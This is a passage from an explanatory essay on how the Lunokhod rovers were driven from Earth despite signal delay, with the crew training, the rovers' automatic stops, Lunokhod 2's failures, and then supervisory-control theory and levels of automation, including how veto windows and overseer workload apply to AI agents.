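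The commander took reports from the other four and made the final decisions. On difficult ground, he kept checking the driver's account of the terrain against his own screen. He had his own stop button, so he could halt the rover without giving an order and waiting for the driver to act on it. At second speed, each second saved stopped the rover about half a metre sooner.

The crew spoke in short reports, often just one word, at a regular rhythm, and used numbers as call signs. Loudspeakers carried their conversation through the control centre, and a tape recorder preserved it. At the start of the first mission, members of the other crew sat beside their counterparts, ready to help. The controllers called them a "hot reserve".

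The two crews swapped every two hours because of the strain, over a working day of nine or ten hours. Doctors monitored their heart rate, blood pressure and temperature through body sensors. The head of the medical team said the work was harder on the nerves than even clearing mines, because one bad mistake could end the mission. He gave no measurements to support this comparison.

### Choosing and training the crews

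Nobody had done this job before, so the organisers had to guess which abilities it required. In May 1968 more than 40 military officers arrived at a medical institute in Moscow. Over a month, doctors tested their sight, hearing, endurance, memory, sense of direction and ability to switch attention. Eighteen passed, and 14 remained after interviews. Dovgan explains that a driver had to picture a space he was not in, judge distances from a flat image and think far enough ahead to make up for the delay.

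The officers first split into three groups. One studied the rover's systems at the Lavochkin factory, the future drivers went to the Leningrad institute that was designing the chassis, and the future navigators went to the Space Research Institute. Georgy Babakin, the chief designer of the Lunokhods, told them that they had to understand the circuits and logic behind each button, not just know which one to press.

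Near Simferopol, workers built an imitation lunar surface of about a hectare. From September 1968, the crews practised there with a full-size working model of the rover. The model had no solar panel and received its commands through a 110-metre cable that weighed more than 100 kg. Its television system included an artificial delay equal to the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back.

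The instructors set out stones, markers and other objects and asked each driver to judge from the screen how far away they were. They recorded his estimates on a personal form and compared them with the true distances. Kassel reports that misjudged sizes and distances were the main cause of dangerous situations in training, and that exercises based on an analysis of these errors reduced them to a minimum. The claim comes from Soviet publications and includes no figures, so it is hard to say how accurate the drivers became.

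The crew trained with a model rover that was not lightened to match lunar gravity, on a practice ground that had no copy of the lander. Engineers had rehearsed the descent down the ramps at the factory, but the crew first attempted it on the Moon.

### What the rover did by itself

Lunokhod 1 carried a chassis automation unit, an electronic box that turned radio commands into instructions for the motors and brakes. It could also stop the rover without waiting for Earth. According to Malenkov, it did this if the rover tilted beyond the permitted angle or the wheel motors drew too much current. The tilt limit protected the rover from overturning, and the current limit protected the motors from overheating. After an automatic stop, the crew received measurements that helped them find the cause.

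A rover climbing onto a steep bank could pass its tilt limit while the crew were still looking at a picture of level ground, but the onboard sensor measured the tilt as it happened.

The unit also stopped each turn at the preset angle and limited how long the rover could drive without a break. If a driver had tried to end a 5-degree turn by eye, the rover would have kept turning during the several seconds it took a picture to arrive. Kassel writes that the rover also stopped after a set time without a new command. It therefore came to rest while the crews changed places, and would presumably have done the same if the radio link had failed.

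Malenkov describes Lunokhod 1's limits on driving time and turning as a protection against "possible emotional actions of the driver". These limits allowed the rover to cut short the driver's commands, but the commander, who had more authority than the driver, could decide to lift them.

The automatic stop still needed working brakes. In early trials, the designers had relied on the electric motors to slow the rover, but a test model kept rolling downhill after a stop command, so they added a disc brake to each wheel. An electromagnet held the brake open while the rover drove, and when the current was cut, a spring closed it.

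None of this equipment could detect hazards ahead of the rover. The automatic stop responded to a slope only once the rover was on it, and to an obstacle only if the motors strained against it. People had to spot rocks and craters in the pictures, and detect severe wheel slip by comparing the turns of the driven wheels with the distance travelled. Kassel argued that a rover moving at about 1 km/h had little need to steer itself, but that the need for automatic control would rise sharply with speed.

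The automation could also cause trouble. Each brake magnet needed a strong current to open the brake, for no more than half a second, and then a weak one to hold it open. During the rover's first lunar day, about two weeks of sunlight, the automatic unit left the strong current on too long. The flight engineer noticed that the rover was drawing more current than before during a turn, and the controllers soon found that the windings of all eight magnets had burned out, so the brakes could no longer open.

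Lunokhod 1 drove for the rest of its mission with its brakes on. Its motors could overcome the brakes at first speed. At second speed, the current could exceed its limit even on fairly flat ground, so the crew stopped using second speed and also stopped turning while the rover was moving. Kassel, working from what the Soviet press had published by May 1971, reported that the crew used second speed infrequently. Malenkov's account is more reliable because he had access to the designers' knowledge of the fault.

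### What changed on Lunokhod 2

The designers corrected the brake fault, and in 1973 the crew used both second speed and turns in motion. Lunokhod 2's drivers therefore faced the blind distances given for 2 km/h. With a clear view of 8 metres, the loop time at that speed has to stay below 14.4 seconds. If everything except the picture takes 4 seconds, a new picture has to arrive at least every 10.4 seconds. Only the two fastest of the four rates that Dovgan lists meet that condition.

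Lunokhod 2 also sent its drivers better pictures. Malenkov reports that it had a third navigation camera on a bracket 1.5 metres high, whereas the cameras on Lunokhod 1 were at about the height of a man's waist. The higher camera probably let the drivers see further, since it looked down at a steeper angle. The web page *Lunokhod* adds that the new rover sent pictures more often, but gives no rates. Without figures for either improvement, we cannot tell how much of the rover's extra speed they made safe.

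Lunokhod 2 may have driven its entire 39 km without an automatic stop for dangerous tilt. Basilevsky reports in *Lunokhods 1 and 2 in the History of Lunar Research* (2021) that the rover's roll-and-pitch sensor failed before it left the lander. On Lunokhod 1, this sensor was inside the automation unit and was part of the safety system. If Lunokhod 2 had the same design, its automatic stop could not respond to tilt, though it could still have responded to motor current. This is an inference from the design, since Basilevsky does not discuss the automatic stop. He does say that people could still estimate the tilt from the angle of the horizon in the navigation pictures, which reached them with the same delay as everything else they saw.

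## What happened to Lunokhod 2 in 1973

Lunokhod 2 drove about four times as far as Lunokhod 1 in less than half the time, although the radio delay was the same. Both rovers drove only by day and shut down for the lunar night. Lunokhod 1 lasted eleven lunar days, until its heat source ran down and it froze. Lunokhod 2 lasted four lunar days and the beginning of a fifth, from 16 January to 10 May 1973.

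| | Lunokhod 1 | Lunokhod 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | About 10 km | About 39 km |
| Average per lunar day | 0.9 km | Nearly 10 km |
| Longest distance in a lunar day | 2.0 km (first six lunar days) | About 14 km |
| Time between driving pictures | 7 to 20 s | About 3 s |
| Second speed | Unusable after the brake fault | Usable |
| Signal delay, there and back | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |

Sources give different totals for how far Lunokhod 2 drove. The first published figure was 37 km. Dovgan gives 42 km, as does Lakdawalla (2010) in *Lunokhod found on the Moon*. The best figure is 39 km, because it was measured from the wheel tracks. According to LROC, teams at Moscow State University and Washington University in St. Louis each traced the tracks in photographs from lunar orbit, including ground the rover had covered more than once.

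### Where the extra distance came from

Higher speed explains only part of the gain. Second speed was at most two and a half times first speed, but Lunokhod 2 covered about ten times as much ground per lunar day as Lunokhod 1, and five times as much as Lunokhod 1 on its best lunar day, so it must also have spent more of its time moving. On the night of 19 January, controllers drove it 1,150 metres in a six-hour session, according to the Orwell Astronomical Society (Ipswich). That distance takes 35 minutes at 2 km/h, about 10 per cent of the session, and longer at first speed. Lunokhod 1 moved for about 2 per cent of a typical session.

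Better pictures made both changes easier. Smithsonian magazine reports that Lunokhod 2 sent its drivers a picture every three seconds. At that rate, the blind distance at second speed was only about half the distance a driver could see clearly. The third camera, mounted higher than the other two, also improved the view. In its report after the mission, the communications team recommended mounting the next rover's cameras at least six feet (1.8 metres) up and letting them turn independently, so that the crew could look sideways without turning the vehicle.

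The crews had also practiced for ten months on Lunokhod 1, becoming confident enough to let the rover keep going as long as they saw no clear hazard. But practice alone did not steadily increase the distance it covered each lunar day. Kassel lists 1.5 km for the second lunar day, then 1.9, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.0 km. The comparison is rough, because the brake fault kept Lunokhod 1 at first speed and the scientists had it spend several lunar days examining one large crater.

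The Lunokhod 1 team had no detailed photographs of the area from orbit, and Basilevsky recalls that they did not know what lay beyond the few tens of metres its cameras could show. Lunokhod 2 started out the same way. Soon afterwards Harold Masursky, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, brought to a meeting in Moscow detailed photographs of the landing area taken from orbit by Apollo 15. The team could now recognise hills in the rover's panoramas, work out its position from their directions and plan a route. The photographs probably arrived too late to explain the long drive of 19 January, four days after the landing. They helped mainly with choosing where to go, since the driver still had to find the rocks in front of the wheels on his screen.

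The clearest evidence for the value of information comes from a stretch of about 2 km that the rover drove three times. On the second and third passes, the crew followed the rover's own tracks, which Basilevsky says was safe and let them go fast. The rover, the crews and the signal delay were the same as on the first pass, but the crews now knew that the ground would bear the rover and that it could get past any obstacles there.

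Lunokhod 2 drove farther partly because its managers wanted it to. Basilevsky told LROC that they were thinking mostly of showing what the rover could do and setting a distance record. Before the launch, engineers had also replaced a faulty timer and repeated all the tests on the communications system, which used up part of its working life. According to Smithsonian magazine, the drivers made up for this by driving much faster. High temperatures on the Moon also led the team to take fewer panoramas, which required the rover to stand still.

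There is little sign that greater autonomy contributed. No participant describes the rover having a new ability to detect obstacles or choose a path. The one known improvement to the automation was the corrected brake control, which let the rover carry out faster commands from Earth but left every choice of route to the crew. The improvements were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each one added, but most gave people more information or let them use it sooner.

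### A missing tilt sensor

Lunokhod 2's roll-and-pitch sensor failed before it left the lander, so the rover probably had less automatic protection than its predecessor in one respect. Dovgan remembers the navigation system failing during the flight. This may be the same fault, because the navigators also relied on the sensor. The crew had to judge the rover's tilt from the horizon in the delayed driving pictures.

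These estimates were good enough for scientific use. Basilevsky noted them in his diary, including those for places where the rover tested the soil. He and his colleagues later used them to confirm the first mission's finding that lunar soil tends to be weaker on steeper slopes.

The failure may also have disabled the automatic stop for dangerous tilt, since Malenkov describes only one gyroscope for measuring tilt on Lunokhod 1. But losing the stop probably did not decide Lunokhod 2's fate. Basilevsky put the rover's roll and pitch at about 20 degrees each in the crater where its final troubles began. According to a Soviet press account that Kassel quotes, Lunokhod 1 drove through a crater while leaning up to 30 degrees to one side, so a stop with similar limits would probably not have triggered at 20.

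### The stop command of 11 February

The first lunar day passed with only minor faults. When driving resumed on 11 February, after the two-week night, the rover kept moving towards a crater until the crew had repeated the stop command three times.

The engineers traced the fault to a scrambler, a device in the radio system that encodes signals, and switched to a backup. During the third lunar day the backup began to fail too, so they moved to a radio channel on a different frequency. These details are more reliable than most of what participants recalled decades later, because they come from a 125-page report that the communications team wrote in the months after the mission.

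The crew had seen the crater, recognised the danger and sent the right command. The commander's separate stop button would not have helped, because its signal used the same radio system. If the crew waited for the usual confirmation before each new attempt, the rover would have travelled 4.6 metres at second speed over two failed attempts and almost 7 metres over three.

An onboard timer like the one on Lunokhod 1 would have ended the run without relying on the radio, if the crew had set it short enough. Human control depended on equipment that could fail without warning, and the crew found out that it had failed when they needed it.

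### The dispute over the hills

The next conflict was about where the rover should go. After driving about 7 km across a plain of old lava, Lunokhod 2 reached a group of low hills on the southern edge of Le Monnier, the crater where it had landed. Basilevsky wanted to study the hills thoroughly because they belonged to the Moon's older highlands. The managers disliked the long stops required for stereo pictures and other measurements, and sent the rover back north over his protests.

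Basilevsky telephoned Cyrill Florensky, the head of his laboratory in Moscow. Florensky called Alexander Vinogradov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Vinogradov called Sergei Kryukov, who ran the company that had built the rover. Kryukov agreed that the hills mattered and told the control centre to follow Basilevsky's suggestion. By then the rover was about 2 km out on the plain. The crew turned it round, drove back along its tracks, took several panoramas and drove north again. The detour added about 6 km, which served the managers' goal of distance as well as the scientists' interest in the hills.

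This account comes from one of the parties. LROC's *Lunokhod 2 Revisited* attributes the first departure to the rover's difficulty on the slopes. Both reasons may be true, since that difficulty would have strengthened the case for leaving.

Scientists had less influence at the start of the first mission, when they had to follow the driving over a loudspeaker in another room. Basilevsky eventually carried a chair into the control room without permission and stayed. The chief designer's deputies told him the machine was a Lunokhod, "not Lunostop", when he asked to stop and photograph some rocks.

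The appeal through Moscow took far longer than any command to the rover. Even at second speed without a pause, driving 2 km takes the rover an hour. The delay did little harm because the managers' decision was easy to reverse. The rover was undamaged and could safely follow its own tracks back to the hills.

### The decision in the crater

On 20 April, near the end of the fourth lunar day, the crew were driving north on the far side of Fossa Recta, a long, straight valley. The Sun was behind the rover, so objects hid their own shadows from the cameras and the ground looked smooth. Lunokhod 1's crews had avoided a similar problem by stopping for three days around each lunar noon, when the lack of shadows made driving too dangerous.

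According to Basilevsky's diary, the rover entered a crater 5 metres across at 05:05. The crew lost the signal, probably because the tilt had turned the antenna's narrow beam away from the Earth. At 05:13 the soil probe was over the crater's inner slope but could not reach the ground. The rover then backed out and was clear of the crater by 05:15. Craters of the type Basilevsky recorded are usually an eighth to a tenth as deep as they are wide, so this one was probably only 50 to 60 cm deep.

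Lunokhod 2's lid had to be open during the day so that the solar cells on its inner side could collect sunlight. The open lid stuck out behind the body, and as the rover manoeuvred, it touched the slope and picked up soil. The controllers noticed at once because the charging current dropped.

In a note that Basilevsky printed with the diary, Dovgan writes that the crew proposed closing the lid before driving out and that the managing group refused. Dovgan, who says he was driving, explains elsewhere that the crew had closed the lid in similar situations before. This time they were ordered to leave it open, because the closed lid would cover the radiator on top of the rover and the electronics might overheat. That concern was reasonable, but the drive out took about two minutes, and none of the accounts suggests that the rover would have overheated in that time. The team could also have reopened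 the lid once the rover was out, whereas they had no way to clean soil off it.

The accounts differ over who was to blame. Basilevsky told Smithsonian magazine in 2004 that the crew should have stopped, closed the lid and taken a panorama to see where they were. That same year, Dovgan gave an explanation to Ron Creel, an engineer who had worked on the Apollo lunar car. In Creel's retelling (*Coping with Dust for Extraterrestrial Exploration*, 2017), an inexperienced ground crew drove into the crater with the panel open and the rover began to slide. The claim that the crew was inexperienced is hard to reconcile with Basilevsky's crew list, which has the same people for both missions. Dovgan's note about the refusal dates from 2011, and as the driver he had an interest in how people saw the decision. But Basilevsky, who was in the control centre during the mission, repeats the note without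 disputing it.

In every version, people on Earth chose to move the rover with its lid open. The signal delay hardly affected that choice. The rover was in the crater for eight minutes before it backed out, which was enough time to exchange pictures and commands more than sixty times. The crew could not directly see the lid against the slope, and if Dovgan is right, the most experienced drivers did not make the final decision.

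Several accounts, including Dovgan's, say the rover entered the crater on 9 May. The diary's date of 20 April is more convincing, because Basilevsky wrote it down at the time with the session number and the minutes. The April date also fits the later overheating. Soil reached the radiator when the team closed the lid for the night, and the last night of the mission fell between 20 April and 8 May, when they woke the rover again. If the rover had entered the crater on 9 May, there would have been no night before it overheated.

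### Soil on the radiator

The drop in charging current was not serious in itself, but closing the lid with soil on it was dangerous. The team had to close it at sunset to keep the rover from freezing. The lid folded down over the radiator with its solar cells facing inwards, so the soil on them fell onto the surface that was supposed to shed the rover's heat.

A radiator in sunlight has to give off more heat than it takes in. Lunokhod's radiator had a smooth coating that absorbed very little sunlight and radiated heat well. A fan circulated gas between the radiator and the instruments. Soil on the radiator absorbs more sunlight because it is darker than the coating, and it insulates the surface beneath, so less of the rover's heat escapes.

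Creel's figures for the Apollo lunar cars show how large the first effect can be. Their radiators absorbed 7 per cent of the sunlight that fell on them when clean, but about 35 per cent when dusty on Apollo 17 and close to 45 per cent on Apollo 15. Full sunlight at the Moon carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a radiator facing the Sun would absorb about 95 watts per square metre when clean and between 480 and 610 when dusty. Lunokhod's radiator had a different surface and an unknown amount of soil on it, so these numbers show only the scale of the problem. The Apollo astronauts tried to brush the dust off, with very limited success, and Lunokhod 2 had no crew to try.

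After the team opened the lid again in May, the temperature inside began to rise. Basilevsky realised that the rover would soon fail and asked the controllers to drive it towards nearby mountains that interested the geologists. "We will die like heroes," he told them. The managers would not take the risk. The rover covered about 500 metres in its fifth lunar day, first south and then north.

During a session on 10 May, the engineers found that the temperature inside the rover had reached 47 °C. Lunokhod 1's instrument compartment had normally stayed between 10 and 30 °C. The controllers switched off the onboard systems and ended the session, and the rover never responded again. The communications team's 1973 report gives the time of its loss as 15:25 Moscow time that day. Dovgan says the signals stopped on 11 May, but the report is better evidence because it was written that year and gives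 an exact time. The mission officially ended on 4 June.

That report instead stresses that the transmitters were well past their guaranteed life when contact ended. Smithsonian magazine takes this to mean that its authors blamed the communications system. The earlier trouble with the scramblers makes a radio failure plausible. But the authors were responsible for the radios and had reason to point out that the equipment had lasted longer than promised. Transmitters can keep working past their guarantee date, and the temperature of 47 °C in the same report supports the overheating explanation. Both causes may have contributed, since heat could have made worn transmitters fail.

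## Supervisory control and the levels of automation, from 1967

When a Lunokhod driver ordered a 20-degree turn, equipment on the rover ended the turn without another command from Earth. In 1967, three years before the first Lunokhod landed, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed a much more capable version of this arrangement in IEEE Spectrum. The two had already measured how much move-and-wait slowed operators in their work at MIT. They suggested placing a computer beside the distant machine, with enough sensors and programming to complete a short task by itself. The operator would send a goal, such as picking up a block, and the computer would work out the movements. They called this supervisory control.

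### Paying for the delay once per task

In move-and-wait, every wait adds the full delay to the job. Nobody can shorten a signal's trip to the Moon, but a machine that does more with each command needs fewer commands, and so fewer waits. For example, a job that takes twelve separate movements under direct control, with a wait after each, might take only three commands and three waits with a machine that can grasp, carry and place an object by itself.

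| Signal delay, there and back | Waiting with twelve movements | Waiting with three commands |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 2.6 seconds | 31 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Mars at its closest, about 376 seconds | 75 minutes | 19 minutes |

Ferrell and Sheridan thought direct control might be tolerable on the Moon but not on Mars. They gave the shortest delay for Mars as 188 seconds, which is roughly the one-way travel time. The table uses twice that figure because an operator also has to wait for the signal to return, and this longer delay strengthens their argument.

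Their design has three loops. One connects the distant computer to its own sensors and motors, so it never has to wait for Earth. Another runs through the operator, who sets goals, adjusts the machine and can take direct control if necessary. The third is on Earth, where a second computer simulates the distant machine so the operator can immediately see the likely result of a command, much as Braisted's marker did for drivers. A later definition published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists five jobs for the supervisor: planning the automatic work, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

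Ferrell and Sheridan also considered a robot that could deal with every contingency alone. They preferred to keep a person involved, partly because a person can make the computer's problem much smaller by dividing it up. In their example, a mechanical hand has to move block A across a ten-by-ten grid while block B is in the way. The hand can be open or closed. The hand and the two blocks can each be in any of 100 positions, so the number of possible arrangements is

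2 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000

If the operator first orders the machine to move B aside and then to move A, the computer can solve two separate problems. Each problem involves the hand and one block, and has only 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 arrangements.

The operator also needs a way to state such goals. A colleague developed a programming language called Mantran for the MIT manipulator. It was built around an instruction to move in a given direction until a sensor reached a given state. An operator could tell the hand to move forward until it touched something. Under direct control, he would have had to stop the hand and wait for a picture to see whether it had touched anything.

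Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be fastest when the delay was short. As the delay grew, they expected the fastest arrangement to leave more decisions to the machine. They drew this as a graph without numbers, because the experiments were only beginning.

### What the simulations found

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea on a simulated hand. A screen showed two fingers, a block and a narrow hole in the ground. The operator had to put the block in the hole, using knobs to move the fingers and switches to open and close them. A run failed if he knocked the block over, squeezed it too hard or let it hit the ground too fast.

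Three automatic routines could take over the most precise parts of the job. One gripped and lifted the block, another searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and released it. They used simulated sensors at the hand, such as touch sensors inside the fingers, so they didn't depend on the delayed picture. The operator still had to bring the fingers to the block and carry it most of the way to the hole. Two operators did the job with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds, about five times the signal delay to the Moon and back.

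| Condition | Operator A: average time | Operator A: commands | Operator B: average time | Operator B: commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, direct control | 90 s | 20 | 91 s | 22 |
| No delay, three routines | 140 s | 19 | 129 s | 17 |
| 12.8 s delay, direct control | 260 s, later 210 s | 32, later 30 | 230 s | 24 |
| 12.8 s delay, three routines | 207 s | 21 | 286 s | 16 |

With the delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators, but they did not reliably save time. Operator A was hardly faster with them than when he later repeated the task under direct control, and Operator B took about a quarter longer. Without a delay, the job took about 50 per cent longer with the routines, which irritated both men.

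Part of the explanation is that the routines themselves were slow, because they brought the heavy simulated block to a stop before each new step. Subtracting the times without a delay gives a better idea of how much time the delay added. For operator A, it added between 120 and 170 seconds under direct control but only 68 seconds with the routines, as the theory predicts. For operator B, it added 140 seconds under direct control and 158 with the routines.

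McCandlish found that the operators kept waiting even when a routine had made the wait unnecessary. They had little reason to hurry, because he had told them to use as few commands as possible and not to aim for speed. Both operators said the routines made the task much easier with the long delay, and operator A objected when he had to work without them again. The experiment therefore supports supervision as a way to reduce effort, but it doesn't show how much time supervision saves.

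Later work with real manipulators was more favourable. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three levels of supervision and found an advantage both with no delay and with a three-second delay. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, timed six tasks in 680 runs, all without a delay. The tasks included removing a nut, opening a valve and digging with a shovel.

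To remove a nut, the operator placed the mechanical hand on it and gave a signal. The computer then turned the nut, pulled back to test whether it was free, and repeated this until it came off. Supervision worked better than manual control with switches, a joystick, or a "master" arm whose movements the manipulator copied. A master arm that also let the operator feel the forces on the manipulator was slightly faster than supervision, but led to more errors.

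Brooks and Sheridan expected a delay to increase supervision's advantage, but had not yet tested this. Their times include positioning the hand and running the routine, but not teaching the routine to the computer. The comparison therefore favours supervision most for jobs repeated often enough to make up for the teaching time. The sample was also small, with three people for most tasks and only one for the valve and digging tasks.

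### Ten levels

Supervision can cover anything from a computer that suggests a route to one that drives on its own and reports later. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) arranged these possibilities in ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, to counter the common idea that a system was either automated or not. Their undersea vehicles could face delays like those in controlling a rover on the Moon from Earth. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, so a sound signal takes about 2.7 seconds to reach a vehicle 2 km away and return.

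The table paraphrases the version of the scale that later came into general use, with a rover approaching a crater as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | At the crater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The driver studies the picture and steers |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every route the rover could take |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the three best routes |
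| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends going left, and the driver steers |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The rover goes left once the driver presses a button |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | The rover announces a left turn and makes it after 30 seconds if nobody objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The rover goes left and sends a report |
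| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The rover goes left, and the crew can request a report |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | The rover goes left and reports only events that its program classes as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The rover goes where its program sends it, whatever the crew command |

A person carries out the action at levels 1 to 4. From level 7 up, the computer acts without permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Teleoperation is at level 1, and per-step approval of an AI agent is at level 5.

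### Approval and veto

At both level 5 and level 6, a computer selects an action and a person can prevent it, but the levels differ in what happens when the person does not respond. Suppose an AI agent has written an email to a customer while the agent's owner is on a flight without a connection. At level 5, the email stays in the outbox until she lands and approves it. At level 6, it goes out after ten minutes unless she cancels it, so it reaches the customer without her having seen it.

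A veto works only if it arrives before the action:

veto window > loop time

The loop time here runs from the moment the computer announces the action to the moment a veto takes effect. If the window is shorter than that, the person cannot veto the action. The computer has full autonomy over it, and she learns about it afterward, as she would at level 7. A two-second window would be too short for a rover on the Moon even if the crew responded instantly, and a five-minute window would always be too short for a rover on Mars.

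A slow overseer has the same effect as a distant machine. Take an overseer who needs a minute per request on average and answers requests in order. In the simple queue model used earlier, the share of her answers that come after the window has closed is

share too late = e^(−window ÷ average response time)

For a window of ten minutes, this gives:

| Share of her day that requests fill | Average response time | Vetoes that arrive too late |
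|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | Less than 1% |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 90% |

The system is nominally at level 6 in all three rows, but in the last row it is close to level 7. The agent has gained autonomy because requests have piled up, even though nobody has changed its permissions.

Sheridan and Verplank's original wording of level 6 avoided this problem by requiring the computer to inform the human in plenty of time to stop the action. The later version allows a "restricted time" for a veto but does not require that time to be long enough.

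Silence is also hard to interpret at level 6, because the overseer may agree, may not have looked, or may have lost the connection. A veto can fail to get through, as Lunokhod 2's stop commands did in February 1973. At level 5, the machine waits if the connection fails.

Waiting can also be unsafe. A rover with a draining battery may need to turn its solar panel towards the Sun before anyone on Earth can approve the turn. The choice between the two levels therefore depends on whether an unapproved action or a delay would do more harm. Approval also gives little protection if people approve requests without reading them.

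### Four stages

One number cannot show which parts of a job are automated. A smoke alarm detects smoke and treats it as a sign of fire but leaves people in the building to choose what to do, while a sprinkler system can detect the heat and put out the fire without them. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided automation into four stages. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists these as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and executing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

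Lunokhod 1 shows why the division is useful. Its level of automation differed greatly between ordinary driving and stopping for dangerous tilt or motor current, which it did automatically.

| Stage | Ordinary driving | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: cameras sent pictures at a rate the crew chose, without picking out hazards | High: onboard sensors measured tilt and motor current |
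| Analysing it | Low: the driver judged rocks and craters against a grid on his screen | High: the automation unit compared the readings with fixed limits |
| Choosing an action | Level 1: the crew chose the route and speed | Level 7: the unit stopped the rover, and the crew learned of it afterwards |
| Acting | Fairly high: onboard equipment ran the motors and ended turns and timed runs | High: the unit stopped the motors and applied the brakes |

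The placements are a matter of judgement, because the ten levels describe the choice of an action and fit the other stages only loosely. Even so, averaging the two columns would be misleading. It would put Lunokhod 1 at level 3 or 4, which would suggest that it recommended routes to its drivers, and it never did.

In terms of the four stages, Lunokhod 2's better pictures improved the gathering of information, while the choice of route stayed at level 1.

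### Choosing a level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a procedure for choosing how much to automate. It gives designers an ordered set of questions but does not calculate the right level of automation.

1. Identify what the system has to do and which of the four stages a machine could take over.
2. Choose a provisional level for each stage.
3. Ask how that level would affect the people involved. Would it leave them with too much work, less aware of what is happening, too trusting, or out of practice? Adjust the level if necessary.
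4. Ask how reliable the automation is, and what a wrong decision or action would cost. Adjust the level again.
5. Repeat the checks until they no longer call for a change.

For example, a computer that marked dangerous rocks in Lunokhod's driving pictures would have automated part of the analysis stage. It would have reduced the driver's work, but he might have stopped looking for rocks that the computer had missed. The analysis had to stay with the driver because nobody in 1970 could have supplied a computer that marked rocks reliably. Even in 1979, the Stanford Cart's computer was too slow for this and too large to put on a rover.

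The automatic stop gives the opposite result. It relieved the crew of an urgent job and sent them measurements afterwards, so they lost little awareness of the rover's condition. It compared a few readings with fixed limits, which was simple enough to do on board. A missed stop might also have let the rover overturn and ended the mission, which was far worse than losing some minutes to a needless one.

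In general, the three researchers favoured high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions when a mistake would have serious consequences, but they accepted it when a person would have no time to respond.

When a machine is controlled with a delay, that exception matters a great deal, because it covers everything that can go wrong within one loop time, which was at least seven seconds for Lunokhod. A rover can tip over on a slope in that time, so the decision to stop has to be automatic. Choosing which valley to explore could wait for hours, so the delay was no reason to give that decision to a machine.

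### Objections to the levels

In a 2012 review that Shneiderman quotes, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, called autonomy levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. People can easily read a scale from 1 to 10 as a measure of progress and expect each new machine to reach a higher level than the last. A development team might then work towards level 6 without asking whether anyone would have time to use the veto.

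Sheridan's defence is that the scale described possibilities and was never meant to guide design. He commented in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". This defence is fair, but it does not help those who use the scale as a plan. Engineers have continued to write similar scales, including six levels for self-driving cars and, more recently, several for AI agents. Such frameworks are still debated. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal's special issue that opened with a paper by David Kaber on the assumptions behind them.

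Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) raise a different objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They call levels of autonomy incomplete and insufficient for designing complex human-machine teams, mainly because the levels take too little account of interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other. A designer who only decides which of them does a job can overlook what each needs to know about the other. Robin Murphy, a co-author of the Defense Science Board's report, makes a related prediction in a "law" that Shneiderman also quotes. She expects any robot in use to fall short of its intended autonomy, and this shortfall to reveal that the robot and the people responsible for it lack ways to coordinate.

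Lunokhod 1's brakes illustrate this objection. The automation unit controlled them without asking the crew, which puts that function at level 7 or above. A designer cannot tell from the level whether the crew could detect a fault in the unit. The crew learned of one only after it had burned out the brake magnets. An earlier warning about the current might have saved the brakes without changing their level of automation.

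The levels cover some interdependence, since levels 7 to 9 specify when the person receives information. They also specify who has the final say, which remains a question even in a well-designed team. Johnson and colleagues make a good case against using the levels alone, but a designer can still use them to decide who can approve or veto an action, and work out separately what the crew and the rover need from each other.

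Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the scale's assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He says his own textbook repeated it. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | A surgical robot that helps a surgeon make finer cuts |
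| **Low human control** | A mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

He thinks designers should usually aim for the top right and avoid excess in either direction. He cites the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to override it. His examples of useful limits on people include a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. He also rejects the hope that computers will become teammates. Johnson and colleagues disagree with him on this, although they also criticise the levels.

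Lunokhod's timed runs support Shneiderman's argument, because they increased both what the rover did by itself and the crew's control over where it went. The onboard timer ended a run without waiting for Earth, so the driver could expect the rover to stop close to where he wanted.

The two dimensions are harder to separate when there is no time for a person to respond. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act at once. A long loop time adds many more events to this category, including some that a driver in the vehicle could easily handle. The crew of a distant rover can control what happens during the delay only by deciding beforehand where the rover goes, how long each run lasts and what will make it stop.

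## How well people supervise automation: the evidence from 1983

Supervisory control depends on a person who can step in when the machine meets something it cannot handle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at stepping in. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control, and drew some examples from aircraft cockpits.

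### Bainbridge's argument

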